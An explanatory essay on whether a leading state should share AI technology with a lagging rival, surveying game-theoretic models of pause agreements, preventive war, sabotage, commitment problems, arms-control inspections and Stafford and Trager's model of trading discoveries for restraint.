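At the start of the pause, the laggard would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, so the leader has time to respond. But chips keep accumulating while research is on hold, so a secret programme that starts later has more of them to use. A programme started at month 12 of the pause would catch up in 8.61 months, and one started at month 24 in only 5.74, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months just after month 18.9, and from then on the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

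Different assumptions move that date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
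| The laggard has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so worth more to both governments. When the two states have equal computing power, the laggard is still six months behind but advances entirely through its own research, and it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between the two could start if inspections cost half as much. This is a strong reason for a leader not to share chips, because sharing them would shorten the time it has to respond to cheating.

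The dates depend on two further assumptions. Gan treats the agreement as lost once the cheater passes the frozen frontier. In his simulation, a laggard that does this still finishes second, because it can no longer learn from the leader and its own research is much slower. The dates therefore apply only if being ahead for a while is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use the capability before anyone finishes. The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. In the scenario from which Gan takes his timings, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught the laggard cheating would rather stay paused than race. The agreement can hold in that scenario only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly.

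In this game, a large lead gives the leader more time to respond, but a laggard that expects to lose an open race has less to gain from an agreement that preserves its weak position. If the leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of half, the last month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 per cent it falls to 2.9.

A leader could make up for this by sharing benefits, though Gan doesn't examine that option. In the 55 per cent case, suppose the leader transfers 0.06, about 2 per cent of what it gets from the pause, to the laggard for as long as both keep the agreement. Both then gain equally from the agreement, and by the same formulas it can hold until about month 15. This works only if the transfer doesn't speed up the laggard's programme.

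## How a leader that expects to decline chooses between sharing and confrontation

A leader with a shrinking lead wants to settle early, but it can also use force to stop its rival while the leader is still stronger. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how often declining powers use force this way. Most of them were considering economic and military strength rather than a single technology.

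### Who attacks when the gap closes

A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, set out in *World Politics* (1958), holds that one dominant state arranges the international order to suit itself, and that war becomes likely when a large, dissatisfied state grows roughly as powerful. Organski expected the challenger to attack, because the order no longer reflects its strength. He and Jacek Kugler tested the theory on the great powers from 1860 to 1975 in *The War Ledger* (1980). They found that the strongest states fought major wars with each other only in periods when one was overtaking another, and in only half of those periods. According to the theory, a leader that shares technology brings the period when war is likely closer, unless sharing also makes the challenger less dissatisfied.

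Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a declining power can raise more resources, expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, cut its commitments, or weaken the challenger through a preventive war. He thought preventive war was the most attractive response. Cutting commitments can include concessions to the challenger, and sharing technology would be one such concession. Gilpin warned that concessions can invite further demands. John Ikenberry has since argued for another option, in which the leader uses its remaining strength to build institutions that will still protect it later.

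Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), reversed Organski's account. He argued that it is usually the dominant military power that starts a major war, once it expects a deep and unavoidable decline. If there are only two great powers, the declining one may attack even when they are nearly equal. Jack Levy, who studies preventive war, adds that the rising state doesn't have to be on course to overtake the stronger one, because even a limited shift in power can weaken the stronger state's bargaining position enough to provoke a strike.

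If Organski is right, the United States should worry most about what China does as it draws level in AI. Copeland's theory implies instead that the danger comes from the United States itself, so China would have a reason to reassure it.

### When fighting beats any peace the laggard can offer

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why a declining leader may fight even when both states would prefer a peaceful division. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalises the argument.

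Suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it from then on. If the leader fights now, it wins with probability p1 and bears losses that average cL a year. Fighting is therefore worth p1 − cL a year.

If the leader keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is the whole prize. With a weight of d on the future, this year counts for 1 − d of the total. From next year the laggard is stronger, and the leader's chance of winning is only p2. The laggard could then get 1 − p2 − cR by fighting, where cR is its own cost of war, so the leader has to leave it at least that much and can keep p2 + cR. The leader fights if

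p1 − cL > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cR)

Suppose d = 0.9, fighting costs each side 0.1, and the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning today. Fighting is then worth 0.60 to the leader, and peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9(p2 + 0.1). The two are equal when p2 is about 0.46, so the leader fights only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 46 per cent.

Suppose the leader expects 40 per cent. Both states would do better with a permanent 70–30 division than with a war now, which would leave the leader with 0.6 and the laggard with 0.2. But next year the laggard could get 0.5 by threatening to fight, so it would no longer accept 0.3. The leader foresees this and attacks. Fearon stresses that the leader has this motive even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept.

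The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | The leader fights if its later chance falls below |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| The laggard sets the terms, as in Fearon's model | 66% |
| War destroys a fifth of the prize, as it could in Powell's model | 39% |
| War costs each side 0.05 | 56% |
| War costs each side 0.2 | 24% |
| The leader puts half as much weight on the future as on the total (d = 0.5) | 10% |

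The inequality has the same structure as the one in Powell's model, where the declining state also makes the offers, but Powell assumes that war destroys a share of the prize instead of imposing fixed costs. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and takes everything the two states save by avoiding war, so the leader has much more to fear from decline.

A short-sighted government is less likely to start a preventive war, because it cares less about the worse terms it would face later. The losses from war matter even more. If each side would lose the equivalent of a third of the prize by fighting, the leader in this example prefers peace even if its later chance of winning falls to zero. A nuclear war would surely cause greater losses than that, so the argument applies to the United States and China mainly for attacks that both expect to stay limited.

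Keeping the peace can also be expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. He did not attack. Powell shows that if two very patient states spend more on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers war, even without a power shift. A leader that expects to pay for an AI race for decades would face a similar calculation, which could also make it more willing to make concessions for an agreement.

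### What the laggard can pay in advance

The laggard would usually like to give the leader enough to prevent a fight, but in this model it can offer only this year's prize. With p2 at 0.40, peace gives the leader an average of 0.05 a year less than fighting. An immediate extra transfer worth half a year's prize would make up the difference, if the laggard could make one.

*War with Sovereign Debt*, by Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, models a rising state that can borrow to buy off the declining leader. In the paper's illustration, war costs half a year's resources and the rising state will have an even chance of winning once it has grown. Its future is then worth about nine years' resources, and it can offer the leader far more if lenders will advance some of that. But lenders hold back when the rise is uncertain, since a state that fails to grow may default. Among shifts of the same expected size,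 unlikely but extreme ones are therefore the most dangerous, such as a nuclear weapons programme. Lenders would face much the same risk with an attempt at transformative AI that is unlikely to succeed.

A laggard in AI might make other concessions, such as surrendering chips or letting inspectors into its data centres, before the leader gives up anything. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Thomas Chadefaux has studied this kind of bargaining, in which states negotiate over power itself.

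### A decline that takes years

The basic inequality covers a single sudden fall. The same reasoning can cover any number of years. Let pt be the leader's chance of winning t years from now. The leader fights today if, for any future year,

d^t × (1 − pt − cR) > 1 − p1 + cL

The left side is what the laggard can be sure of getting from that year on, even if it gets nothing before then. The right side is what remains of the prize after the leader has received as much as it could get by fighting. If the left side is larger, no peaceful division can satisfy both states.

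In the example, the right side is 0.40. A single ten-point fall in the leader's chance, from 70 to 60 per cent, is far too small to cause a war. But if the leader expects to lose ten points a year for five years, the left side reaches 0.413 and the leader fights at once. If it expects the decline to stop after four years, the left side reaches only 0.394 and there is no war.

The leader may also wait before attacking. Suppose it expects its chance to stay at 70 per cent for some time and then drop to 40 in one step. When the drop is three years away, the left side is 0.36 and the leader keeps the peace. A year later it is 0.405 and the leader attacks, although the balance of power hasn't yet changed. Krainin (2015) showed more generally that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay. A stable gap in AI is therefore weak evidence of safety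 if the leader expects the laggard to overcome its chip shortage in a few years.

### How sharing changes the calculation

An unconditional gift of know-how makes the leader's problem worse. Suppose that, without sharing, the leader's chance of winning will fall to 50 per cent next year. Peace is then worth up to 0.64, more than the 0.60 from fighting. If the gift lowers the leader's later chance by another five percentage points, peace is worth just under 0.60, and the leader would slightly prefer to fight.

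Sharing can make the leader prefer peace if the laggard agrees to restraint in return. Suppose the leader expects its chance of winning to fall to 40 per cent, and would therefore fight. It offers know-how that lowers its later chance by five points, and in return the laggard gives up work that would have lowered it by 15. The leader's later chance is now 50 per cent, so it prefers peace.

However, if the laggard takes the know-how and continues its programme, the leader ends up at 35 per cent, and peace is worth only about 0.51. Assuming the leader would discover a breach too late to respond, it should accept the deal only if it thinks the laggard is at least 70 per cent likely to comply. Better monitoring would lower this threshold, as would sharing the know-how in a form that the leader can withdraw.

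If the leader is pulling away, the laggard is the one in decline. If the laggard has a 45 per cent chance of winning today and the other numbers stay the same, it fights if it expects that chance to fall below about 18 per cent. A leader that shares just enough to keep the laggard at 18 per cent still averages about 0.65 a year, even if it concedes the whole first year's prize, whereas a war now would give it 0.45. This is a stronger argument for unilateral sharing than any that a shrinking lead provides, but it applies only if the laggard really could fight and believes that the leader will go on sharing.

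### How declining powers have behaved

How often decline appears to lead to war depends on which cases a researcher counts. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2022) cites Graham Allison's finding that 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war. Taylor looked only at wars, so his claim leaves out every decline that passed peacefully. Allison chose dramatic rivalries, which probably raises his figure too.

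In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. Between 11 and 15 of these states retrenched, meaning they cut their foreign commitments. Six of the 15 later regained their rank, while none of those that refused to retrench did. This is good evidence that decline seldom forces a state to fight. It is weaker evidence about sharing, because a state can bring troops home without strengthening its rival. States may also be more likely to retrench when their decline is easier to manage.

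Daniel Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) uses game theory to show that a state with limited resources and several challengers may do well to concede to some of them and save its strength for the others. Britain did this around 1900, when it gave way to the United States in the western hemisphere while Germany was building a fleet. The United States has only one close rival in frontier AI, so it has less to gain from conceding to one rival to save strength for others.

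Germany in 1914 is the usual example supporting Copeland's argument. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and according to Levy they wanted a war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. But Fearon thinks German leaders hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so fear of decline made them readier to risk war but probably didn't cause the war by itself. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed that a stronger Russia would keep the promise.

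The type of government may also matter. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) claims that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has started one against a rising challenger. That would be reassuring about the United States as a declining leader, but less so about China as a laggard that expects to fall further behind. However, the claim about democracies depends on how preventive war is defined. Fearon interprets the American-led war against Iraq in 1991 as an attempt to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could dictate terms, which is a preventive motive.

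The theory is also hard to test statistically because it concerns the power leaders expected their rivals to have, whereas most data record the power states actually had. Bell and Johnson (2015) point this out in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* and develop an empirical model to deal with it. The problem would be severe for AI, where informed people disagree about what will happen in the next two years.

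It is also unclear how often power shifts quickly enough for the theory to apply. The shift must be larger than the total the two states would save by avoiding war, and Powell concedes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that this may seem implausibly large. States can often offset a change by spending more on arms. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts Japan and West Germany, whose economies grew fast in the 1980s without alarming the United States, with Iran, whose economy was not catching up but which could transform its position by building a nuclear bomb. AI combines the two cases, since a state might acquire a decisive military capability through ordinary commercial growth. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant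 risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### A preventive war game in the laboratory

Abbink and colleagues tested the theory on students at Nanjing Audit University. In each of 20 rounds, a rising player and a declining player divided two pies of ten tokens, one after the other. The rising player made both offers, and the declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens. If they fought, each lost five tokens. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning if it fought over the first pie, but only 30 per cent if it waited for the second.

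In the basic game an immediate fight was worth 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most ten at that stage, so the declining player should always have fought. The researchers then varied the conditions:

| Version of the game | Prediction | How often the declining player attacked at once |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 57% |
| First chance of winning 70% instead of 80% | Peace | 41% |
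| The rising player's promise is binding | Peace | 44% |
| Players exchange messages for two minutes beforehand | War | 29% |
| Same partner and roles in every round | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs nine tokens | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs one token | War | 72% |

Most of the differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but much smaller. Promises that the rising player could break had no measurable effect on the other player's decision. Binding promises helped, but less than predicted, partly because in 42 per cent of cases the rising player promised too little in total to make peace worthwhile.

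The effect of conversation is harder to reconcile with the theory, because nothing the players said was enforceable. Many pairs who could talk settled on an equal split, either halving both pies or giving each player one whole pie. Fairness may have made an equal split the obvious agreement, and the equations leave fairness out. An equal split of AI capability would be much harder to define or check. The students were also playing for small sums, and the rising player could never attack.

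When fighting cost nine tokens and the rising player offered the whole first pie, the declining player attacked only 8 per cent of the time. Both the theory and the experiment therefore suggest that attacks with little loss to the attacker deserve the most attention.

### Sabotage instead of sharing

Sabotage takes fewer resources than any other way of attacking an AI programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would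 escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see more of what they are doing.

If the threat of sabotage holds the laggard back, the leader doesn't need to share anything. But the laggard can make the same threat, so the leader has to give up its own hope of dominance.

Critics doubt that the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, while a state that relies on sabotage has to judge how close its rival is to a dangerous capability. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find this very hard to observe. A state that misjudges its rival's progress could act too late or attack needlessly. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, also questioned the analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition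 for AI Advantage* (2025).

Sabotage also achieves less than war does in Fearon's and Powell's models, where the winner keeps the prize permanently. In the worked example, a leader whose chance of winning a war is about to fall from 70 to 50 per cent can keep 80 per cent of the prize each year before the fall and 60 per cent afterwards. Sabotage that delays the fall by a year therefore gains the leader 20 per cent of one year's prize. The leader may have to repeat the operation every year against a rival that is learning to hide its work, and the losses from a single serious retaliation could exceed the gain.

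A leader could enforce a sharing agreement by threatening to sabotage the laggard's programme after a breach. Sharing is less risky for a leader that can carry out this threat. The threat would work best if the leader shared chips kept in data centres whose locations it knows, and hardly at all if it shared know-how or model weights.

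## Why neither side can easily trust a promise about shared technology

The threat of sabotage does little to protect a deal over know-how, so the two states have to rely mostly on promises. Suppose the leader hands over its training methods and the laggard agrees in return not to train its largest models for five years. The laggard could then restart its programme immediately, and it would be better at training models than before.

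If the leader instead delivers the methods in yearly instalments, the laggard takes the risk. The leader moves ahead while the laggard holds back, and after a few years the laggard may be too far behind to catch up even at full speed. Its threat to restart would then no longer deter the leader from withholding the remaining instalments. Each state therefore wants the other to go first. Cash doesn't solve this, because the laggard has just as little reason to trust a promise of later payments.

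### How one concession makes the next one cheaper to demand

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that bargain over something that makes its owner stronger, such as territory. They divide the territory again in every round, and the shares they held in the previous round determine each side's chance of winning a war. One state demands a share, and the other can either fight at its present strength or give up some land and be weaker in the next round. The first state demands just enough to make those two choices equally good for the other, which gives way.

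Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 a round, and both states count each round half as much as the one before it. Owning all of it forever is then worth 2. Each state starts with half the territory and an even chance of winning a war. War would reduce the second state's payoff by 0.2, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.2, or 0.8, to that state.

Now suppose that each percentage point of territory adds two points to its owner's chance of winning. If the second state gives up 3.3 points, it keeps 0.467 this round and has a 43.3 per cent chance of winning in the next, when fighting will be worth 0.667. With that value counted at half, its total is 0.8, the same as from fighting now. But because fighting will be worth less in the next round, it will then give up 4.4 points to avoid a war. The table continues the example and compares it with a case in which each point of territory adds only half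 a point to the chance of winning.

| Round | Demanding state's share, strong effect | Newly conceded | Demanding state's share, weak effect | Newly conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| 1 | 53.3% | 3.3 | 56.7% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 57.8% | 4.4 | 61.1% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 63.7% | 5.9 | 64.1% | 3.0 |

With the strong effect, each concession is a third larger than the last, and the weaker state eventually loses everything. With the weak effect, the concessions shrink and the division settles at 70 to 30. Neither case leads to war, because a state cannot credibly threaten to fight over a small enough concession.

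Fearon finds that war becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in military strength. Suppose the demanding state wants a hilltop that would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. Even if the hilltop has no other value, giving it up would leave the second state with 0.7, less than the 0.8 it would get by fighting, so it would rather fight. War follows if the demanding state would also rather fight than go without the hilltop. Otherwise the second state keeps the hilltop. Powell later showed that a large, rapid shift in power causes war here, as it does in a preventive war, although here the concession itself produces the shift.

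Fearon doesn't discuss technology, but his argument applies well to it. Know-how that a laggard receives this year improves its research next year, which puts it in a stronger position to ask for more. The leader loses less at first by sharing know-how than by giving up land, because it can still use what it has shared, but it can't take know-how back the way an army can retake land. With AI, some transfers might also shift the balance of power all at once. Sharing a better way of cleaning training data would narrow the gap only a little, but sharing a model that could do most AI research might cause such a shift. A leader could reasonably share many small improvements and still refuse to share the model, whatever the laggard offered.

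### Bargaining over power itself

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models a rising state that can give up some of its future strength in advance. It starts with the usual model, in which a large enough shift in power leads to war. It then adds resources, such as cannons, that affect who would win a war but have no other value, and lets the states bargain over these too. In this version war never happens, however large the expected shift, because the rising state can hand over enough resources to cancel the shift.

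States have made such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid frightening Britain into an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of five powers, the United States destroyed 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones, giving up much of a building programme that would have overtaken Britain.

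For this to work, states must be able to transfer power in small amounts, increase or reduce it, and see what the other side has. Know-how only partly meets these conditions. A leader can release it one method at a time, but the others may not work without the last one. Chadefaux accepts that a similar problem arises with a state's first nuclear weapon, where the rising state may have to concede either too much or too little.

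Adjustment is harder still, because a state can add to a rival's know-how but cannot remove any. Chadefaux himself writes that states typically cannot give up or transfer knowledge. His answer is that knowledge produces power mainly in combination with material things, so a state can compensate by giving up some of those. He suggests the formula

power = M^a × I^(1 − a)

where M stands for material capabilities, I for immaterial ones such as knowledge, and a for the weight of the material side. Suppose a transfer doubles the laggard's know-how. If the two sides count equally, the laggard would have to give up half its chips to stay as powerful as before. If know-how counts three times as much as chips, it would have to give up seven-eighths of them. China is already short of chips and would hardly accept that.

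Chips also differ from cannons in that they produce wealth as well as power. When the same asset does both, Chadefaux finds that war can return if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state will not sacrifice enough today. He suggests that the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, though he admits that a government's patience is hard to measure. If the American lead in AI is growing, China and the United States are such a pair. Concessions also weaken a state against its other rivals. If China gave up chips to reassure the United States, it would have fewer to use against them.

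Chadefaux assumes that both states know everything relevant about each other. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that this condition matters most. According to a summary of their argument in Political Violence at a Glance, a military build-up takes time to pay off, so a stronger rival that can see the build-up can threaten to strike before it is complete, leaving the weaker state no reason to start. A build-up leads to war only when the rival is unsure whether it is happening. If the states shared technology, both would see the know-how change hands, but the leader could not easily see what the laggard's researchers did with it afterwards.

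### When inspection reveals too much

The laggard could try to remove this doubt by letting inspectors into its laboratories. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that states often refuse because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn things that help their own government attack or outcompete the inspected state. Suppose a state would cheat unless inspectors had at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it, but any inspection with more than a 40 per cent chance would reveal enough to make attacking that state worthwhile. No inspection could then satisfy both states. In the model, if inspectors learned only whether the other state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was.

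Iraq in the 1990s illustrates how weapons inspections can threaten a government's security. The security office that had hidden Iraq's banned weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the programmes would also learn how he was protected. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Saddam's domestic opponents. Iraq had ended the programmes but still blocked visits to his palaces, and American officials took these refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

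Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, a shortage the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them.

Inspectors who check what an AI data centre is training may learn how its owner trains models, so verifying a promise can itself transfer know-how. The leader has more to lose from this, which gives it a reason to share, since inspectors cannot steal methods it has already handed over. A leader that had shared its older methods could open the sites that use them without revealing much more, while keeping its newest work elsewhere. The laggard would then want to know what was happening at those other sites.

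Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 weapons technologies to see why states have managed to limit some and not others. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and a close inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

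| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships: agreements that relied mainly on spying |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: no agreements |

Satellites show how a technology can move into the worst group. As satellites became more capable, spacecraft that could repair them could also sabotage them. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was peaceful but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

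Nuclear power plants are also hard to tell apart from the early stages of a weapons programme, yet many states let inspectors into them. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they recognised that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The inspectors would learn little about the rest of its armed forces.

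General-purpose AI probably belongs in the worst group, because the same model can check a company's software for errors and search an enemy's network for weaknesses. The evidence is indirect, because Vaynman and Volpe left technologies that only support or improve weapons out of their analysis, which excludes much of AI. They note that most of these technologies share both unfavourable features and that no international agreement limits them, but they think states also had little to gain from such limits. States have much more to gain from limiting AI if a race could end in catastrophe. They could also limit how much computing power each may use, whatever the purpose, which would make it less important to tell the uses apart.

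### Five ways to make the promises more believable

The leader can divide the transfer into small steps and check compliance after each one, as the American plan of 1946 proposed for atomic information. If it hands over a tenth of the know-how at a time, a laggard that cheats early gets only a tenth. But this works only if the leader stops when it finds a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute that is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A laggard that believed this would expect to get away with cheating. Small steps also offer little protection if one of them causes a jump in the laggard's power. And under the strong effect in Fearon's example, the steps can add up to the leader's complete defeat even though no single step is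 worth a fight.

Continuing deliveries give the laggard a reason to comply for as long as it wants the next one. They work best for things that lose their value quickly, such as access to the latest model, since a laggard that has stored up enough no longer needs the leader. As in Li Gan's agreement game, the threat to stop deliveries also works only if the leader is likely enough to detect a breach in time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce but harder to reach, because terms that will last for decades are worth holding out for. In a fast AI race, the leader can lose much of its lead while the two sides hold out.

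A leader that runs the system on its own machines and can revoke access is well protected, except against distillation, but it can also cut off a laggard that has kept every promise. Governments do withdraw access when relations break down. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. A laggard whose hospitals, factories or government offices depended on the leader's model would risk having them shut down in a quarrel over Taiwan.

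A deposit could protect the laggard against this. The leader would put up something valuable and lose it if it cut off access without good reason, and the laggard could do the same for its promise to hold back. The deposit has to be large. If a state would gain 100 from breaking the deal and has an even chance of being caught, it must stand to lose at least 200. No realistic sum would be enough if breaking the deal could bring lasting military superiority. Whoever holds the deposit may also be tempted to invent a breach and keep it. The best deposit is therefore something the owner values highly but the holder has little use for, such as a data centre on the rival's territory that cannot run without the owner's codes. But a rival with physical control of the chips might be able to bypass the codes.

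Under third-party custody, an outside body, rather than either state, could hold the know-how or the deposits, check compliance and decide when to release what each side has earned. Coe and Vaynman point out that an outside inspector could in principle avoid the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state has complied. But both states would have to trust such a body to be competent, impartial and secure against spies, and few organisations could persuade the United States and China of all three.

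A device can sometimes help check compliance without revealing secrets. American and Soviet negotiators spent years on a treaty to ban intermediate-range missiles, which needed inspections because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In 1987 the two sides agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

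Custody also doesn't settle who would act on a breach. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German coal and steel under a common authority so that neither country could secretly use them to prepare for war. The authority could impose fines but had no force of its own. Chadefaux thinks it was still useful because it would have given early warning if a member was deliberately breaking the rules. An AI custodian could give a similar warning, but the warning would help only if the state that received it still had time to respond.

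## A model of which lead sizes allow technology to be traded for restraint

If the leader delivers know-how in instalments, the laggard may fall so far behind while it waits that it can no longer threaten to restart its programme. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager suggest avoiding this by setting the instalments so that the gap never grows. They use a game-theoretic model to work out how large the gap can be if both states are to keep such a deal.

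*The IAEA Solution* is a working draft from July 2022, marked preliminary and not for citation. The Centre for the Governance of AI lists no later version on its page for the paper, and a 2025 paper proposing similar institutions for AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, still cites the 2022 draft. One of the 2022 draft's two main results rests partly on numerical computation, but the draft gives its equations in full, and solving them reproduces the outcomes in its main example.

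### How the race and the deal work

In each period, a state can do research at a cost of 1, with a fixed chance of making one discovery. Each discovery builds on the one before, so the gap between the states is how many more discoveries the leader has made. A laggard can overtake the leader through a run of good luck.

One of the coming discoveries will be transformative AI, but neither state knows which. The next new discovery always has the same chance of being the decisive one, however many came before it. The first state to make that discovery wins the race. In every later period, the winner receives a benefit and the loser is harmed.

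Each ordinary discovery also has a value of α per period, forever. A state that has a discovery to itself gets all of α, and once both states have it, each gets half. When the leader shares a discovery, it therefore loses α/2 per period, and the laggard gains the same amount.

Research can also cause failures, such as an accident, misuse by terrorists, or a weapon that tempts states to strike first. A failure harms both states equally, whichever caused it. Stafford and Trager assume that a state runs no such risk when it adopts a discovery that the leader has already tested.

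Suppose the leader has made 12 discoveries and the laggard has made 10. Under the deal, when the leader makes its 13th, it hands over the 11th, so the gap stays at two. In return, the laggard does no research. If the leader ever withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard does research, the deal ends for good and both race. The leader never shares the last discovery, transformative AI.

The leader gains certainty that it will win. The laggard learns almost as fast as it would have alone, without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one is experimenting. Stafford and Trager suggest that a treaty could require the leader to hand over everything it had discovered up to a certain date, or to release particular advances on a schedule.

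### When the laggard is far behind

In the model, whether a laggard gives up once it is far enough behind depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. A state with no hope of winning may still do research for their everyday benefits.

In Stafford and Trager's main example, each period of research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, and each new discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. Every period in which one state does research harms each state by 0.25 on average. Each state values the next period at 95 per cent of the present one. With those numbers, a very distant laggard drops out on its own if α is below about 0.33, because it expects to lose more from research than it gains.

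If α is between 0.33 and 0.5, the distant laggard would continue its research, but the leader prefers to share. The leader loses half of α per period if it hands over one more discovery, and 0.25 per period from failures if the laggard does its own research. It shares as long as the first loss is no greater than the second. If α is above 0.5, the leader refuses to share, and the two states race however wide the gap becomes.

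The same comparison suggests that a leader should offer discoveries that would do it little harm if a rival used them, perhaps ones that are useful in medicine and have little military value. If a rival's use of such discoveries lowered the leader's payoff by 0.25 per period or less, the leader in this example would keep its promise to share them at any distance, even if it had no fear of losing the race.

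### Why a deal may need a middle-sized gap

In the main example α is 0.9, so a leader that is far ahead will not share. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. The table shows how much each state gains over all future periods by keeping the deal instead of breaking it, in units of one period's research cost. The draft plots these differences, and the figures in the table come from solving the draft's equations.

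| Gap (discoveries) | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +3.3 | −4.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | +0.8 | +2.2 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 | 17% | −0.5 | +5.8 | The leader stops sharing |
| 4 | 12% | −1.3 | +7.8 | The leader stops sharing |

At a gap of one, the laggard has about a one-in-three chance of winning and will not give that up for a supply of older discoveries. At a gap of two or more, it prefers the supply.

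The leader, by contrast, has more reason to withhold a discovery when its lead is larger. Withholding a single discovery saves it 0.45 per period forever, which is worth 9 in total. But it then has to race, which lowers its payoff by 12.3 if the gap was one, 9.8 if it was two and 8.5 if it was three, mostly because the risk of defeat falls as the gap grows. The gain from withholding therefore exceeds the loss from racing only at a gap of three.

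Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when discoveries come quickly, ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, any one discovery is unlikely to be transformative AI, and the stakes of the race are high.

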